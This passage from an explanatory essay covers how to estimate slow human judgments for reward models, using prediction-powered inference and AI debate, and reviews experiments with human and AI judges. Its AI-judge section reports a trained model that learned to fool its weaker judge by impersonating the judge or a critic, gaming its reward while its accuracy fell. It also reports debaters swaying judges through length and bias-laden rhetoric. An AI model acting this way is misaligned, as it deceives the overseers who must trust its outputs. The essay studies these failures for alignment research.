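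Ranking five systems is much easier than predicting what one person would think of one reply, because errors on individual replies can cancel out when averaged. An average may be enough for a developer who only wants to know how good her reward model is.

### Correcting the quick score

Statisticians call the simplest method of this kind prediction-powered inference. To estimate how often a reward model agrees with slow verdicts, a developer would do the following:

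1. Collect quick verdicts on a large number of pairs, and calculate how often the reward model agrees with them.
2. Draw a separate random sample from the same pool of pairs, and collect both a quick and a slow verdict on each.
3. For each pair in this sample, score the reward model 1 or 0 against the slow verdict, do the same against the quick verdict, and subtract the second score from the first.
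4. Add the average of these differences to the quick agreement from step 1.

In symbols, with *Q* and *S* for the scores against the quick and slow verdicts,

$$\text{estimated slow agreement} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Q_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(S_j-Q_j)$$

Quick raters may share a bias, such as a preference for long replies, but this bias cancels because it shifts *Q* by the same average amount in both sums. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a more general version of the formula, which is also right on average however biased the cheap labels are.

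Suppose the developer has 2,000 quick labels and 200 pairs labelled both ways. The reward model agrees with 78 per cent of the quick labels. On the 200 pairs, the quick and slow verdicts differ 40 times. The slow verdict matches the reward model's choice in 11 of those cases, and the quick verdict matches it in the other 29. The mean difference is (11 − 29)/200, or −0.09, so the estimated rate of agreement with slow verdicts is 0.78 − 0.09 = 0.69.

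In the earlier example of 100 pairs, the quick score gave little information about how often the model agreed with the slow verdict, because nobody knew how often the model and the slow verdict both differed from the quick one. The double-labelled sample measures this, and here it happened in 11 of 200 pairs.

The estimate still depends on which pairs happened to be in the samples. Its standard error, meaning the typical size of that chance error, is

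$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{N}+\frac{c-d^2}{n}}$$

where *a* is the quick agreement, *c* is the share of pairs on which the quick and slow verdicts differ, and *d* is the mean difference. The table compares the example with a case in which slow judgment changes only 5 per cent of verdicts. The last column uses what *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) calls the effective sample size, which is the number of slow labels that would give the same precision by themselves.

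| Verdicts that differ | Mean difference | Estimate | Standard error | Standard error from 200 slow labels alone | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.09 | 0.69 | 0.032 | 0.033 | 205 |
| 5% | −0.01 | 0.77 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 528 |

When a fifth of the verdicts differ, the 2,000 quick labels are worth about five slow ones. Collecting a million more quick labels would lower the standard error only to 0.031, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the correction. When a twentieth differ, the same quick labels are worth more than 300 slow ones, but the quick score was off by only one percentage point before correction. Quick labels therefore help most when the quick score is already close to the slow one, and a developer who worries that slow thought would overturn many verdicts has to pay for slow labels.

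She can do somewhat better by giving the quick labels less weight, which means multiplying *Q* by a number λ below 1 in both sums. In the example with 20 per cent, a λ of about 0.5 would lower the standard error to 0.029, which is equivalent to adding about 60 slow labels. But she has to estimate the best λ from the same small sample, and may get it wrong. Eyre and Madras (2024), in *Regression for the Mean*, found that with very few expensive labels the tuned method can be less accurate than ignoring the cheap ones. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, calculated that for normally distributed data, the tuned method avoids this only if the correlation between cheap and expensive labels is at least 1/√(*n* − 2), where *n* is the number of double-labelled pairs. That is 0.07 for 200 pairs and 0.35 for 10. Scores of 0 and 1 aren't normally distributed, so this is a rough guide,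 but the correlation in the example is about 0.5, so 200 pairs should be plenty.

The method depends on the double-labelled pairs being a random sample. A developer who sends only suspicious-looking pairs for slow review will overestimate how often verdicts change and correct too much, unless she adjusts for how she chose them. The choice of who gives the slow verdict also matters. Someone who judges the same pair twice may stick to their first answer out of pride. If a different person gives the slow verdict, ordinary disagreement between people will make *c* larger even where deliberation changes nothing.

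A correction can also go out of date. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, people misjudged many more programs after the language model was trained on an easily computed reward. A correction measured on the earlier programs would have been far too small for the later ones. Landesberg and Narayan therefore recommend collecting a small new batch of oracle labels for each system to test whether the old correction still works. It failed this test on one of their five systems, which was deliberately adversarial, so their method gave no estimate of that system's quality.

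Even a perfect correction applies only to the average. Slow thought would change 40 of every 200 verdicts, but the correction doesn't identify which 40, so a developer can't use it to decide which reply to the young poet to reward.

### Debate as a short cut

Training requires a verdict on each output. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed getting better verdicts through debate, in which two AI systems defend different answers before a human judge. The judge picks a winner, and developers train both systems to win. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* states the underlying hypothesis that the most convincing way to debate is to give true and useful answers.

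Irving and Askell give the example of two systems debating where someone should go on holiday. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and the first has no reply. The traveller reads four short statements instead of comparing everything about the two places, which might have taken her days.

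The judge's verdict can stand in for those days only because a skilled debater would have used a better argument if they saw one. If the debater speaking had three possible things to say at each of six turns, there would be 3⁶, or 729, possible debates, and the judge reads only one. When the advocate of Alaska chooses the passport argument and loses, that is evidence that the heat, the cost and the jet lag would have lost too. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), relies on debate for this reason, to approximate an overseer with unlimited time.

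All this assumes a competent judge. Debate extends the abilities of a judge who can follow arguments she would never have thought of and check the facts they cite. But a judge who readily accepts whatever suits her prejudices will reward debaters for appealing to them, and debate will make her verdicts worse. Irving and Askell therefore expect debate to correct a judge's errors if her ability is above some threshold and amplify them if it is below. They call this only an intuition, and add that the threshold might differ so much between questions that even strong judges would often fall below it.

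In one of their own informal trials, two experts debated a question in theoretical computer science. A lay judge believed the liar because she had misunderstood the question, and the honest expert never noticed her mistake. They let judges ask questions in the next debate, and every judge identified the liar.

### What human judges did

The first experiments used reading questions from *QuALITY*. In 2022, short debates did not make judges more accurate. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debaters who could see the story helped judges who could not. According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), debate helped when the debaters were skilled humans but not when they were GPT-4. By 2024, language models could debate well enough to help human judges, who did better in Khan and colleagues' study after a debate than after questioning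 a single adviser.

In the successful experiments, the debaters had evidence that the judge lacked, so part of the gain may have come from the quotations they passed on rather than from their arguments against each other. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that the advantage shrinks when the judge can also see the text. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested debates without hidden evidence, using weaker language models as judges. The judges did not consistently answer better than they did unaided.

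Later experiments with people also had mixed results. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told evaluators that a language model was right most of the time but not always, as a real overseer would know. In one study, some evaluators read the model's arguments for both possible answers before talking to it. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall. In another study, evaluators researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them even when they were false. The model was a 2023 version of GPT-4, so its arguments were weaker than those of current models, but the second result is about people, and it shows that longer research doesn't necessarily bring evaluators closer to the truth.

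The benefit was clearer in the 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues, where people became more accurate after reading an AI debate. They had started below chance, partly by design, since about half began with a false belief about the topic. Even afterwards they were right only 57.6 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A developer who trained a system on these verdicts would reward the false answer about 42 per cent of the time.

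A developer could make better use of quick judgments by asking judges how confident they were. Across the debate and discussion conditions, accuracy was 61.3 per cent overall but 75.0 per cent for judgments with confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Only 27.6 per cent of judgments met that threshold. The developer could accept those and send the rest for slow review, but she would have to keep testing whether high-confidence judgments were still more accurate after training had made the debaters more persuasive.

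The threshold becomes a practical problem when debaters learn what sways a judge. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) gave 369 people debates about detective stories. They had slanted some of the debates with rhetoric that appeals to common biases, which moved verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether that side was right or wrong. They had kept only slanted debates that changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so arbitrary rhetoric might have less effect. But trained debaters would choose rhetoric that works in much the same way.

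None of these experiments directly tests whether debate predicts slow judgment, because the researchers compared the judges' verdicts with known answers. A direct test would have some participants judge a debate for ten minutes and others investigate the same question for ten hours, then compare their conclusions. For questions of fact, the known answer is a better standard than either group's judgment, but the young poet's question has no known answer, so this comparison is the only one available.

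### When another AI is the judge

Developers who want millions of verdicts are likely to use a language model as the judge. In recent experiments, an AI judge's initial knowledge doesn't seem to determine whether debate will help it. With no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 per cent after reading Carro and colleagues' debates, while Gemma, a small model, fell from 72 to 48 per cent. Those two results are consistent with a threshold of knowledge above which debate helps, but Claude Sonnet 4 started level with GPT-5.2 and fell to 79 per cent, although that fall could be due to chance.

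Elasky and colleagues suggest a more specific condition. In their version of debate, one model proposes a solution to a programming or logic problem, a second model, the critic, agrees or disagrees, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. Debate made the judge better at telling right solutions from wrong ones in three of five combinations of models, and made no difference in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions and the judge checked what the critic said. Where it didn't help, judges checked much less once the critic had given its opinion, and took that opinion as evidence. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rebuttals added nothing. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five combinations are too few to establish a rule.

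Those models did not learn from the verdicts, but Kenton and colleagues trained one that did. It solved mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge, at first without a critic, and soon learned to fool the judge. By 60 per cent of the way through training, almost all of its solutions contained remarks that impersonated the judge or a critic, and its accuracy was falling while its reward rose. They then trained it to play a critic as well, which earned whatever reward the solver lost. Accuracy now peaked at 74.7 per cent instead of 72.6, compared with 77.3 per cent for a model trained on the correct answers. It also stayed near its peak, which is more useful than the two extra points because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

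Some of their other results fit less well with the hypothesis that truth wins. In early trials the critic won almost every debate by writing at great length, until the researchers limited its critiques to 150 words. When they used the answer key to reward a critic for persuading the judge of the correct verdict, it learned to do so only slowly. When they showed the judge two solutions side by side, as in ordinary reward modelling, the solver learned to fool the judge even faster than when the judge saw only one.

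### Beyond the slowest judgment

Someone has to make slow judgments before anyone can check an estimate of them. Evans and colleagues collected slow judgments, hid them, and compared them with the predictions. The developer with 200 double-labelled pairs paid for 200 slow verdicts. Either could collect even slower judgments and check estimates of those. Evans and colleagues point out that a professional fact-checker's ruling is an especially slow judgment, so an algorithm could try to predict it from judgments that took six minutes. They did not try this, but a researcher could check such predictions against existing rulings.

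To check a prediction of what someone would judge after a month of thought, somebody has to think for a month. An idealized judgment can never be collected, so researchers can't hold one out to test whether an algorithm predicts it.

Extrapolation from quicker judgments can't fill the gap, because different trends can fit the same data. Suppose researchers measure what share of raters prefer the candid reply to the young poet after 1, 10 and 100 minutes of thought, and find 50, 60 and 65 per cent. These are two of the trends that fit those figures exactly:

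| Time for thought | If the change halves at each step | If the change shrinks by 5 points at each step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 50% | 50% |
| 10 minutes | 60% | 60% |
| 100 minutes | 65% | 65% |
| 1,000 minutes (17 hours) | 67.5% | 65% |
| 10,000 minutes (a month of full-time work) | 68.8% | 60% |
| 100,000 minutes (most of a working year) | 69.4% | 50% |

One trend levels off near 70 per cent, and the other returns to an even split. The researchers would need about 2,800 verdicts, and about 47,000 hours of raters' time, to have an 80 per cent chance of telling them apart at 17 hours. They could then rule out one trend, but others would fit all four figures and diverge later. A reversal is also plausible, since the women who gave reasons for choosing a poster seem to have gone back to their old way of judging within weeks.

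Researchers can at least test a method of extrapolation on judgments they already have. They could use only judgments made within ten minutes to predict the verdicts people reach after two hours, then compare the predictions with the actual verdicts. A method that passed several such tests would deserve some trust for predicting judgments that take somewhat longer than those it was tested on. It would deserve less trust for predicting judgments after unlimited deliberation, especially if long reflection changes people's aims in ways that shorter judgments may not reveal.

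Questions of fact depend less on slow judgments because their answers can be checked another way, such as by weighing a whale or running a program. Irving and Askell recommend testing debate on such questions first, and acknowledge that without another source of truth, nobody can measure whether debate reached the right answer. Kenton and colleagues say the most critical open question is whether their results carry over to tasks without a checkable answer, where a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a merely plausible one.

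For the young poet, a researcher could still check whether debate, a panel's discussion and a week of solitary thought all lead judges to favour the same reply. Agreement between such different methods would be some evidence that more thought would not change the verdict. But all three rely on human judges, who may share a bias that none of the methods removes.
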